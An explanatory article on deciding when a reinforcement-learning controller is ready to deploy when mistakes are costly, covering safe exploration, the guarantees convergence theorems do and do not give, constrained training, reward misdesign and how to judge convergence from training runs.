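# When to deploy a controller trained by reinforcement learning if mistakes are costly

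## Learned controllers and mistakes that cannot be undone

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, without being shown the right action. It receives a score after each action and gradually shifts toward the actions that score well. This training produces a learned controller, a program that chooses actions for a running system such as a vehicle, a chemical plant or an insulin pump. Researchers have used learned controllers to steer stratospheric balloons and to control the plasma in experimental fusion reactors.

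A controller that learns by trial and error can do far more damage in a chemical plant than in a board game, so someone has to decide when it has practiced enough to run the plant. The common advice is to train it until further training no longer changes it, switch learning off, and then deploy it. How good this advice is depends on how much damage the controller's mistakes do and where it makes them.

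### States, actions and rewards

The standard mathematical model of the problem is the Markov decision process. At each step, the controller picks an action and the system moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The controller then receives a reward, which is a single number. For a vat of bacteria that make a useful chemical, the state could be a set of sensor readings, the action a target temperature and stirring speed, and the reward the production rate. The policy is the rule, often a neural network, that turns the controller's observations into actions.

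Training aims to raise the return, which is the total reward over an episode (one run of the task from start to end). For tasks with no natural end, designers usually make later rewards count for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and keeps the sum finite. It also shrinks distant penalties, which matters for safety. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty 1,000 steps away counts for less than 1/20,000 of its nominal size, and a controller that acts ten times a second reaches step 1,000 in 100 seconds.

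A value function gives the expected return from each state if the controller follows a particular policy from then on. The action-value function, $Q(s,a)$, gives the expected return if the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy. With good estimates of $Q$, the controller can choose the action with the highest value.

Those estimates improve only for actions that the controller tries. Training therefore includes exploration, in which the controller deliberately tries actions that do not currently look best to learn about them. In the simplest scheme, it picks a random action with some small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise takes the one that looks best. Random actions can damage a real machine, so engineers do much of the training in a simulator, a program that imitates the system, where a crash wastes only some computing time.

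### What makes a mistake severe

Safety engineers distinguish hazards from accidents. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, define a hazard as a potential source of harm, such as high-pressure gas in a canister, and an accident as the harm that follows when nobody controls the hazard well enough, such as the canister bursting. A stronger canister or a relief valve lowers the risk. They point out that a wrong decision by a learned controller need not cause an accident, although they expect wrong decisions to be more likely early in its operation.

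The severity of a mistake depends on the size of the harm, whether the system can return to normal, and whether the controller is still there to learn from what happened. A helicopter cannot recover after hitting the ground, but a vat that runs two degrees too hot cools down again, and the data from the episode improve the next version of the policy.

This difference is easy to miss in an average. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but runs through a crowd, with a 1% chance per trip that someone destroys the robot for good. A detour takes 20 steps and has no such risk. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the detour 80, so a designer who scores trips one at a time will choose the direct route.

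Adding up the trips reverses the ranking. The robot has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 direct trips, and from the 23rd trip onward the detour has the higher expected total. The mistake was to score each trip as if a lost robot would be replaced before the next one. In this example, a longer horizon is enough to correct it.

When gains and losses compound, the average over a fleet of machines can rise while most of the machines fail. Baumann and colleagues describe a gambler who stakes everything on a fair coin, round after round, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. Averaged over all possible gamblers, wealth grows by 5% a round. But one head and one tail leave an individual with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the starting sum, and over time almost every individual ends up with close to nothing. Policies trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm also finished this game with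 less than they started with.

Designers could respond by attaching a larger penalty to destruction. Someone then has to choose the penalty, and Calvo-Fullana, Chamon and Paternain (2021), in *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning*, note that this approach gives no guarantee that the final policy is safe. The alternative is a constrained Markov decision process, which keeps safety apart from reward. In their version, the designer marks out a set of safe states and asks for the policy that solves

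$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(\text{every state visited is safe}) \ge 1-\delta .$$

The second part is the safety constraint. If $\delta$ is one in a thousand, the constraint excludes any policy with a higher failure probability, however much reward that policy collects.

That probability is hard to optimise directly when nobody knows how the system behaves, so Calvo-Fullana and colleagues replace it with the expected discounted time in the safe set, which a program can estimate from samples. The algorithm adds a bonus to the reward for each step in a safe state. It raises the bonus while the policy spends too little time there and lowers it otherwise. With the right threshold on this time, the solution also meets the original constraint up to a chosen time horizon, provided that a much safer policy exists. For a discount factor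 of $\gamma = 0.99$ and a horizon of 100 steps, this condition requires a policy whose failure probability is about 270 times lower than the designer asked for.

All of this concerns the final policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues distinguish learning a safe policy from learning it safely, because a controller can still wreck the system during training even if the final policy is constrained to be safe. Their algorithm works without resetting the system after each attempt, which removes one obstacle to training on real equipment, but they left guaranteeing that the attempts themselves are safe to future work.

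### Exploration where some states are final

Most of the theory of exploration assumes that every mistake can be undone. Algorithms with proven efficiency typically add a bonus for whatever is unfamiliar. R-MAX, for example, adds the largest available reward to every transition it does not yet know well. This strategy makes sense if the environment is ergodic, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other, so the controller can always recover. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) notes that ergodicity is usually presented as a harmless technical condition, although most physical systems would break before any reasonable exploration had taken place. Proofs that learning converges on the best policy also depend on recovery, because they require the controller to keep trying every action in every state, which it cannot do once the machine it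 controls is stuck at the bottom of a crater.

Moldovan and Abbeel instead define safety as the ability to return to the starting state. Suppose an operator may recall the machine at any moment. A policy is $\delta$-safe if, whenever the recall comes, some return policy brings the machine back with probability at least $\delta$, so a higher $\delta$ is safer. A single return policy has to work across the possible versions of the environment, because the operator will not know at the time of recall which version is the true one. Moldovan and Abbeel also showed that a list of forbidden states or actions cannot replace this definition, because the same action can belong to a safe policy and to an unsafe one, depending on how often the policy repeats it.

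Deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large problem. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore optimised against a lower bound on the chance of return, and tested the method on a simulated rover crossing a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could enter craters that it could not leave. The ordinary explorer got stuck in one. Over 15,000 steps it reduced the uncertainty of its height map by 3,214 units of entropy, compared with 7,680 for an explorer with a 98% guarantee of return, 12,660 at 90% and 35,975 at 70%.

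Some caution thus helped the rover learn more, since a stuck rover stops learning. Beyond that point, extra caution reduced what it learned. The best explorer in the test had a guarantee that allowed a 30% chance of being unable to return, a risk few owners of a single rover would accept. These results come from one simulated landscape, though randomly generated grid worlds showed the same advantage over plain exploration. When the researchers computed the guarantee from the average of their beliefs about the terrain, ignoring how uncertain those beliefs were, a nominal 98% level did as badly as no constraint.

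Moldovan and Abbeel could compute their rover's chance of return because it started with terrain heights from satellite data and could measure slopes from a distance. Without such knowledge, no algorithm can guarantee a good outcome. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give an example called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. Some published guarantees avoid this problem by comparing the controller only with the best it could still do from its current state, so a controller that has already taken the wrong action counts as performing perfectly from then on.

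The missing information has to come from outside. Plaut and colleagues let the controller consult a mentor in unfamiliar situations. They proved that, under standard assumptions, its performance approaches the mentor's while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls toward zero. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) allows for a cruder form of help, an action that calls a person to free the machine from a state it cannot leave. This works if a robot is wedged under a table, but not if it has broken apart. A simulator is the third source and by far the most convenient, because the programmer can reset it after any mistake.

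### The cliff-walking example

*Cliff Walking*, a small exercise in the Gymnasium software library of practice tasks, shows what a controller can learn when it is allowed to fall off a cliff. It follows an example in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. The exercise uses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns, with the start (S) and the goal (G) in the bottom corners and ten squares of cliff (C) between them.

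```
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
S  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  G
```

The controller moves up, down, left or right. Each move brings a reward of −1, except that a step into the cliff brings −100 and sends it back to the start. The shortest route goes up one square, along the edge and down again, which takes 13 moves and gives a return of −13. The route along the top row takes 17 moves.

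Two classic algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, disagree about which route is better. After a move from state $s$ to state $s'$, each nudges its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ toward the reward just received plus an estimate of what follows. The difference is in that last term:

- Q-learning uses $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the value of the best next action.
- SARSA uses $r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action that the controller actually takes next, random ones included.

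Q-learning rates each square as if the controller will act perfectly from then on, while SARSA's ratings account for the random actions it takes to explore. When 10% of actions are random, Q-learning learns the path along the edge, and SARSA learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid. Q-learning collects less reward per episode than SARSA during training because it keeps falling off the edge.

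One action in ten is random and one random action in four points down, so each step beside the cliff has a 0.1 × 0.25 = 2.5% chance of a fall. Over ten such steps, the chance of a fall is $1 - 0.975^{10}$, or about 22% per crossing. A fall from the top row takes three downward moves, and the chance of three random ones in a row is about one in 64,000. A 22% chance of losing 100 points far outweighs four extra moves, so SARSA's detour is correct for a controller that will keep exploring.

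Once the random actions stop, the edge policy never falls again, because moves in this grid always go where the controller directs them. It then beats the top row by four points on every crossing, though its estimates have not changed. No amount of further training would have brought the 22% down while exploration continued. But switching off exploration does not replace finishing training. If a half-trained controller's estimates still rank "down" highest in some square above the cliff, it will fall every time it reaches that square.

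The result also depends on a predictable grid. Gymnasium has a slippery version in which the player sometimes moves at right angles to the intended direction. In that version, the edge path is dangerous even with exploration off, because no controller setting can remove the randomness in the environment.

### Train to convergence, freeze, deploy

Convergence, freezing and the removal of random behaviour are separate things, though the common advice treats them as one. Training has converged when more of it no longer changes the policy or its value beyond a stated tolerance. A controller is frozen when its policy no longer changes once it is at work. A frozen controller can still act randomly, because many policies assign probabilities to actions and continue to sample from them unless an engineer sets the controller to take the most likely action.

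Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call the practice "train-then-fix". They find it throughout the field's history, from the backgammon program TD-Gammon in the 1990s to controllers for balloons and for tokamaks, the ring-shaped magnetic vessels that hold fusion plasma. The advice behind it depends on three assumptions.

One is that errors made during training are harmless, an assumption that fails as soon as a training or test environment reaches real systems.

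Another assumption is that training can finish. This has been proven for some algorithms under strict conditions, but a large neural network may keep changing for as long as training continues.

The advice also assumes that the world stays as it was in training. Behdin and colleagues, who want deployed controllers to keep learning, accept that freezing worked in the cases they list. They say it worked because the environment was stable or easy to simulate accurately, or because the job was too short or too local for much to change. Plaut and colleagues raise a related doubt about training only in the laboratory, because a sufficiently general controller will eventually meet situations that the laboratory did not contain, and its behaviour there is hard to predict. In the cliff grid, a controller that falls loses 100 points and returns to the start, but Plaut and colleagues point out that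 a car that crashes cannot make up for it later, however well it drives.

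## What convergence means and what it guarantees

When engineers say a controller has converged, they may mean that the parameters of its policy (the numbers in its table or neural network) have stopped changing, that its return has stopped rising, or that its policy is provably close to the best one. Anyone deciding whether to deploy the controller wants the third kind of convergence, which neither of the first two implies.

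Parameters stop changing whenever the training program shrinks its updates to zero. Many programs do this on a fixed schedule, whether the policy is good or bad. The return can level off while the policy keeps changing, because very different policies can have the same return. For example, a fast policy that sometimes crashes may score the same as a slow one that never does. A policy can also be very close to optimal while its parameters keep changing.

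Proofs of near-optimality do exist, mostly for problems small enough to fit in a table.

### The Q-learning theorem

The classic result concerns Q-learning, one of the two algorithms in the cliff example. The controller keeps its estimates in a table with one entry per state-action pair, and each move changes one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

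The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves toward the new evidence. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that every entry converges to its true optimal value with probability 1, provided that the rewards are bounded, that the controller tries every action in every state infinitely often, and that the step sizes for each pair satisfy

$$\sum \alpha = \infty \quad\text{and}\quad \sum \alpha^2 < \infty .$$

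The reason is easiest to see without the noise. Suppose each update used the average over all possible next states instead of the one that happened to occur. This exact update is the Bellman operator:

$$(BQ)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

The optimal values $Q^*$ are the only table that $B$ leaves unchanged. If the entries of two tables differ by at most $e$, they differ by at most $\gamma e$ after $B$ is applied to both, because the rewards cancel, the two maxima differ by at most $e$, and the discount factor multiplies that difference by $\gamma$. This makes $B$ a contraction. When one of the tables is $Q^*$, each sweep of exact updates multiplies the largest error in the other by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that error at least halves every 69 sweeps.

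In practice, Q-learning learns from single noisy samples, so its error does not fall at every step. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) gives a short proof sketch that handles this with a series of shrinking upper bounds on the error. If the error stays below one bound from some time on, the contraction pulls it toward a fraction of that bound, while the noise averages out until it is too small to matter. The error therefore ends up below a smaller bound, and the argument repeats. Watkins and Dayan instead used an imaginary card game played with a deck of the controller's past experiences. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, has since verified the convergence of Q-learning in the proof-checking language Lean. The theorem is not in doubt, but a real controller may not meet its conditions.

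The condition $\sum\alpha = \infty$ ensures that the steps are large enough in total to correct any initial error. If the steps shrink too quickly, for example as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on for successive visits, the table can settle on wrong values. In the simplest possible task, with one action, a fixed reward and no future rewards, half of the initial error would remain forever. The condition $\sum\alpha^2 < \infty$ makes the noise die out. A constant step of 0.1 violates it, and if the reward in the one-action task is random, the estimate keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation about 23% of the reward's. A step of $1/n$ on the $n$-th visit satisfies both conditions.

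A machine stuck in a crater cannot meet the requirement for endless trials. Even where a machine can meet it, the requirement is unsafe because it includes trying actions that the controller already rates as disastrous. In a live chemical plant, the controller would have to overheat the vat repeatedly to refine its estimate of how bad that is. Watkins and Dayan conceded that the condition is strong, but added that under the theorem's assumptions no method could guarantee the best policy under a weaker one.

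They also pointed out that the experiences need not form a continuous sequence. A simulator can therefore come close to meeting the condition, because it can start each trial in any state, however dangerous. The guarantee then applies to the simulated system, and to the real one only to the extent that the simulation matches it.

The theorem also gives no time by which training will have converged. It describes the limit of endless training, and a table that has not changed for a week may still change when an event occurs for the first time.

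### How much a small error can cost

Training has to stop somewhere, so engineers need a bound on what is still wrong when it does. The contraction supplies one. The Bellman residual of a table is the amount by which one more exact update would change it. Let $d$ be the largest residual over all states and actions, and write $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ for the largest difference between two tables. Then

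$$\lVert Q-Q^*\rVert \le \lVert Q-BQ\rVert + \lVert BQ-BQ^*\rVert \le d + \gamma\lVert Q-Q^*\rVert ,$$

and rearranging gives

$$\lVert Q-Q^*\rVert \le \frac{d}{1-\gamma}.$$

A greedy policy always takes the action with the highest entry in the table. That entry may be too high by $d/(1-\gamma)$, and the entry for the best action may be too low by the same amount, so the policy can lose up to $2d/(1-\gamma)$.

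With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a residual of $d = 0.01$, every value is within 1 of the truth and the greedy policy loses at most 2. Whether 2 is a lot depends on the penalty for a failure. If the penalty is 1,000 and we ignore discounting, a loss of 2 allows 0.2 percentage points more failures than the best policy would have, or one extra failure in 500 episodes. With discounting, a failure 300 steps into the episode counts for only about 49 at the start, so a loss of 2 could allow about 4 extra percentage points. A residual of 0.01 may therefore be too large for a dangerous machine, even though it looks like a strict tolerance.

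The bound describes the worst case, in which small errors all push the same way. *CC-AOS* (2026) proves a similar result for problems that end after a fixed number of steps and where the only decision is when to stop. The loss is then at most twice the sum of the residuals, which for 100 steps at 0.01 each again gives 2. *Taming "data-hungry" reinforcement learning?* (2024) shows that the loss shrinks faster, with the square of the residual, if the system is stable in a particular sense and the value estimate is already close to the truth. Halving the residual then quarters the loss. An engineer who wants to rely on this result must first show that the system is stable in that sense.

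$d$ is hard to measure because it is the largest residual over the whole table, and each residual is an average over next states whose probabilities the engineer usually does not know. Suppose an action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a failure that carries a penalty of 1,000. Leaving the failure out of the calculation changes that action's residual by 0.01, which equals the tolerance above. After 10,000 tries, there is a 90% chance that the action has never failed, and a residual computed from those tries would then look smaller than it is.

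Averaging the residual over sampled states also makes the quality of the policy depend on which states are sampled. *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?* (Geist, Piot and Pietquin, 2016) compared policies trained to minimise the average residual with policies trained to maximise the return directly, using randomly generated decision problems. Maximising the return worked well whichever states were sampled, but minimising the residual worked well only if the sampled states matched those the best policy would visit, which nobody knows in advance. The experiment used exact gradients, so sampling noise cannot explain the difference.

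### How many episodes a guarantee takes

Another branch of theory puts a number on how much training is enough. An algorithm is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-PAC, short for "probably approximately correct", if after a stated number of episodes it outputs a policy whose expected return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, surveys these results. For a table with $S$ states and $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the number of episodes grows as

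$$N \approx \frac{S A H^3}{\varepsilon^2},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. Researchers have also proved a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do substantially better on the hardest problems of a given size.

Steier's example is CartPole, a standard exercise in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. It has four sensor readings and two actions. Dividing each reading into ten ranges gives 10,000 states. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and the policy should come within 1 point of the best possible return, on a scale that runs to 100. The formula gives 10,000 × 2 × 100³ / 1² = 20 billion episodes, which would take almost 1,300 years at two seconds each.

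Ruling out rare failures raises the count further. The formula assumes that each reward lies between 0 and 1, so the penalty for a crash must also fit in that range. If the penalty is 1 point, ruling out even one extra crash per 1,000 episodes requires $\varepsilon = 0.001$, which multiplies the 20 billion by a million.

In practice, controllers learn CartPole in far fewer episodes, because the formula has to hold even for the hardest problem of that size. Steier also describes bounds that depend on the gap between the best action and the others, and these can be far smaller when the gaps are large. But an action that slightly raises the chance of a rare crash has a small gap almost by definition, unless the crash carries an enormous penalty.

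Replacing the table with a formula helps less than one might expect. Steier suggests describing the cart and pole with five features and assuming that the values are a weighted sum of them. The bound for $k$ such features is about $k^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$. For the same 100 steps and 1-point tolerance, this is 12.5 billion episodes, because the extra factor of $H$ cancels most of the saving. The bound also holds only if the values really are a weighted sum of the features, and Steier warns against applying such bounds to features learned by a deep network.

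A more usable product of this theory is the policy certificate, a number computed from the data so far that, with high probability, exceeds the gap in return between the current policy and the best one. Steier recommends deploying a controller only once its certificate falls below the tolerance, which gives engineers a stopping rule. However, algorithms for computing certificates efficiently exist mainly for tabular problems, and a certificate bounds the total lost return without distinguishing lost production from extra accidents.

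### What neural networks take away

Watkins and Dayan warned that Q-learning may not converge if the controller stores its values in anything other than a lookup table. Correcting one entry in a table doesn't change the others, whereas every correction to a neural network also shifts the values of other states, possibly including the value used as the target.

Leemon Baird published well-known examples of the resulting divergence in 1995, and two states are enough to show how it happens. A single parameter $w$ gives state 1 the value $w$ and state 2 the value $2w$. State 1 leads to state 2, then the episode ends. All rewards are zero, so the correct $w$ is 0. Training uses only the move from state 1 to state 2, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a step size of 0.1. The target for state 1 is 0.99 × 2$w$ = 1.98$w$, so each update raises $w$ toward the target but also raises the target. Each update increases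 $w$ by 9.8%, and after 100 updates it is more than 11,000 times its starting value.

Training on the final step from state 2 would pull $w$ back down, but data recorded under a different policy may not contain that step, which is why learning from old data is especially prone to the problem. The underlying difficulty is that temporal-difference learning, the family that includes Q-learning, does not follow the gradient of any known objective, as *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error* (2021) points out. Unlike in ordinary machine learning, there is therefore no measurable error that each step reduces on average.

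Learning can settle on poor values that further training will not improve. This is more dangerous than values that grow without bound, because an engineer is less likely to notice it. Steier considers it the most common failure when a learner approximates its values. This happens because the network usually cannot represent the result of a Bellman update exactly, so training replaces it with the nearest function that the network can represent, and the approximation errors compound from step to step. It can happen even when the values are simple weighted sums of features. For such sums, Scherrer (2010), in *Should one compute the Temporal Difference fix point or minimize the Bellman*, found that the solution temporal-difference learning settles on has no general performance guarantee. Minimising the Bellman residual does have one, although Scherrer gives examples in which each method beats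 the other.

Policy-gradient methods avoid this by working on the policy itself. They estimate which small change to the parameters would raise the expected return, make that change and repeat. They stop at a stationary point, where no small change helps, though a large change might still help a great deal. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) discusses an example in which collisions carry a heavy penalty. While the car still drives badly, driving a little more only lowers the return, so the policy can get stuck on not moving at all. That controller has converged and is quite safe, but it is useless for transport.

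Geist and colleagues cite a theorem that gives a global performance guarantee for a local optimum of this kind. It requires any blend of two available policies to be available too, which is not true of all the policy types in common use. Its error bound contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, or 10,000 for $\gamma = 0.99$, and a second factor that can be infinite if training rarely visits the states that matter. Because the theory is this weak, the evidence for a particular neural-network controller has to come from measuring that controller. The weak theory does not show that the policies are bad, since maximising the return did well in the paper's experiments.

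### When the average policy is safe and the last one is not

Safety constraints add a complication. The usual way to train under a constraint, which Calvo-Fullana and colleagues used, is to give the controller a bonus for safe behaviour and adjust the bonus's weight during training. This weight is called a Lagrange multiplier, and methods that alternate between adjusting the policy and the multiplier are called primal-dual methods.

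The policy and the penalty for mistakes can cycle indefinitely. When the penalty is low, the policy takes too many risks, so the penalty rises until the policy becomes overcautious, and then the penalty falls again. For the standard methods, researchers have proved only that the average over all the policies produced in training approaches the best policy that the constraints allow. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) notes that the averaging is necessary, since there are counterexamples that fail to converge without it.

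Suppose the limit is a 1% failure probability, and training alternates between a policy that never fails and one that fails 2% of the time. Their average failure rate meets the limit exactly. If training ends on the second policy and the engineer deploys it, the machine fails twice as often as the limit allows. To use the guarantee, which applies to the average, the engineer would have to store every policy from training and draw one at random. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners instead deploy the final policy without the guarantee.

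The oscillation is easy to produce. In *ReLOAD* (2023), Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues trained a simulated walker to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Within a single run, the policy swung between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground, which satisfied it. Training could end in either state, though curves averaged over several runs looked stable. In an experiment from *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), a standard method ended on a policy that violated its constraint. A method designed to damp the swings stopped them, but its policy collected far less reward than the best policy.

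If the policy is stored as a table, one can easily compute a single policy that visits states and actions as often as the average of the training policies does. Averaging the parameters of neural networks does not have this effect, so researchers have looked for algorithms with last-iterate convergence, meaning that the guarantee covers the final policy. Moskovitz and colleagues update both the policy and the penalty weight on constraint violations using twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which makes the updates spiral in toward the solution instead of cycling around it. They showed that both updates need this change, so an engineer cannot simply add a better rule for the penalty weight to an existing learning algorithm.

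The newest results need fewer assumptions, but they still do not cover the controllers that most engineers would deploy. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for the final policy, with a number of updates that grows as $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. A tolerance ten times tighter takes about 3,000 times as many updates, and even then the policy may miss the safety limit by $\varepsilon$. The proof covers policies stored as tables and a simple class of policies built from fixed features. The same group's augmented Lagrangian method, proposed earlier in the year, adds a penalty on the square of the violation. It performed about as well as heavily engineered alternatives on simulated robot tasks with neural networks, but its proofs do not apply there.

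Even a correct final policy can become unsafe when it is prepared for deployment. The best policy under a constraint is in general random, unlike in the unconstrained case. For example, if a fast route fails on 1% of trips, a slow one never fails, and the limit is 0.6%, the best permitted policy takes the fast route 60% of the time. If an engineer then sets the frozen controller to always take its most likely action, it will take the fast route every time and fail on 1% of trips, which is above the limit.

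### Converged, and still unsafe

Even if none of these problems arises, so that the table is exact and the residual is zero, the policy is only the best one for the reward that the designer wrote down. For example, a hasty style of driving a 10 km trip might earn 10 points and crash once in 1,000 trips, while a careful style earns 9 points and crashes once in a million. If the penalty for a crash is 50 points, the hasty style averages 9.95 points per trip and the careful one just under 9. A perfect learner will therefore choose the hasty style, and more training will not change that. The careful style scores higher only when the penalty exceeds about 1,000 points.

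Designers of driving controllers have made this mistake on a much larger scale. Knox and colleagues checked nine reward functions from published research and found that seven rank a car that drives well until it crashes halfway above one that stays parked.

For the remaining two, they calculated how often a car could crash before the reward function favoured leaving it parked. The arithmetic is simple if the car earns one point per kilometre, since a penalty of 50 points then makes driving worthwhile as long as the car goes more than 50 km between crashes. A designer who will accept no more than one crash per million kilometres needs a penalty of a million points. Even the most cautious of the nine reward functions would have approved a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 to 17. (One of the nine came from a racing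 game, which they exempt from real-world standards.)

A practical reason to use low penalties is that high ones can produce a car that never moves. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. If performance plateaus before the penalty reaches that value, the plateau is not evidence that training is complete.

Knox and colleagues also found that all eight teams that described their process had tuned their rewards by trial and error. The designer trains a controller, looks at its behaviour, adjusts the reward and tries again. They suspect that the final training run usually lasts longer than the trial runs. If so, the designer has judged the reward by the behaviour of half-trained controllers, and the reward's flaws may not appear until the final controller has fully converged.

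When the reward only approximates the true goal, more training can make a controller worse. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) generated small artificial decision problems, each with a true reward and a series of imperfect substitutes, and optimised the substitutes with increasing force. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true return rose and then fell, so the controller served its true purpose better before it converged than after. The share would differ for real machines, because their designers do not pick rewards at random. Early in optimisation, a policy that improves on the substitute usually improves on the true goal too, but further optimisation can switch it to a very different policy that suits only the substitute. Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the drop.

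## How to tell from training runs whether learning has finished

There is no theoretical stopping time for training a neural-network controller, so engineers rely on measurements taken during training. They periodically save a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, run it for some test episodes and plot its average return against the amount of training. The review *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025) notes that stopping criteria are even harder to define for reinforcement learning than for the rest of machine learning, because performance can swing as the controller explores and its policy changes.

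### Four common checks

The usual check is whether the return curve has flattened. In *Robust optimal well control using an adaptive multi-grid reinforcement learning framework* (2022), a policy counts as converged when each of the last $n$ updates has changed the return by less than a set fraction. This rule compares each update only with the one before, so it misses slow growth. With a tolerance of 1%, a policy whose return grows by 0.9% at every update counts as converged, although another 100 such updates would more than double its return.

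Measuring the reward trend over longer windows helps show whether learning has finished. *UniBYD* (2025), a method for teaching robots to handle objects, fits straight lines to the average reward over the last 8, 32 and 64 epochs (rounds of training). Training stops once all three slopes are below 0.0001, but never before epoch 150. The rule sets no lower limit on the slopes, so it also stops a run whose reward is falling. This saves computing time, but someone still has to check the curve to see whether the reward levelled off or fell.

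A learning curve can also be flat while the policy is still changing a lot. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) reports an example with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. PPO repeatedly collects a batch of experience and uses it to improve the policy, under a constraint that keeps each new policy close to a recent one. On a task with 512 different simulated robot bodies, a weak constraint made the return level off early while the policy kept changing by large amounts. The policy was jumping around a good solution because each step was too large for the noise in the data. When the researchers tightened the constraint on a stalled policy, the policy immediately started improving again and caught up with runs that had used the tighter setting throughout.

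In a harder physics environment, training with standard settings stopped improving before 10 billion steps. With more than a million simulations running in parallel, which reduces both the step size and the noise, the return kept rising up to a trillion steps. An engineer who mistook the first plateau for convergence would have missed that improvement. The final policy from such a plateau is also just the one the last update happened to produce, and it may be less safe than the checkpoint before it.

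Measuring how much the policy changes would expose this kind of plateau, but small changes can mislead too. *Nested algorithms for optimal reservoir operation* (2016) describes an attempt to wait until the policy stayed the same over many episodes, which failed because the available actions kept changing, and the best policy changed with them. The more common method is to wait until the updates to the value table become small, but a falling learning rate shrinks the updates even if learning hasn't finished. Dividing each update by the learning rate removes this effect, but the result is still the error of a single noisy sample, which never settles at zero in a random environment.

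Some engineers watch the value estimates instead. *Accelerating Detailed Routing Convergence through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), on software that lays out the wiring of chips, uses the network's estimate of the return from the starting state. The rule is to train until the variance of this estimate stays below 0.01 over three epochs, though in the run presented, training ended before that, when the estimate looked settled. The check needs no test episodes, but the estimate can settle on a wrong value, so engineers have to compare it with the returns the controller collects.

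The simplest approach is to train for a fixed number of steps. This prevents anyone from stopping the run at a lucky moment, but the number is arbitrary. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) note in *No Representation, No Trust* that controllers for standard test tasks can keep improving beyond the usual step limits, and several of theirs later collapsed.

### Differences between training runs

An engineer cannot tell from one training run whether another would have reached the same result. Training uses random numbers, for example to set the network's initial parameters and to explore, and a number called the seed fixes their sequence. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained the same algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in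 each group. The two averages were significantly different in a standard statistical test ($p = 0.0016$), although the groups differed only by chance.

Fixing the random seed does not make a training run repeatable. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) trained a neural network to predict the flight of a simulated moon lander and used its predictions to plan landings. With the same seed, data and settings, performance collapsed late in training on one model of graphics card but not on another.

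In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained controllers with 100 seeds on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, about 30% of PPO runs failed. The failed runs fell outside the band usually used to summarize results, the mean plus or minus one standard deviation, and the average curve matched no single run. The standard deviation is a good summary for a bell-shaped distribution, but only about 32% of the results were compatible with one. They recommend plotting every run and highlighting the ones at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

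If 30% of training runs fail, an engineer who trains three has a 34% chance of seeing no failures. The chance is 17% with five runs and 3% with ten. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns against concluding from a few runs that the variance is low.

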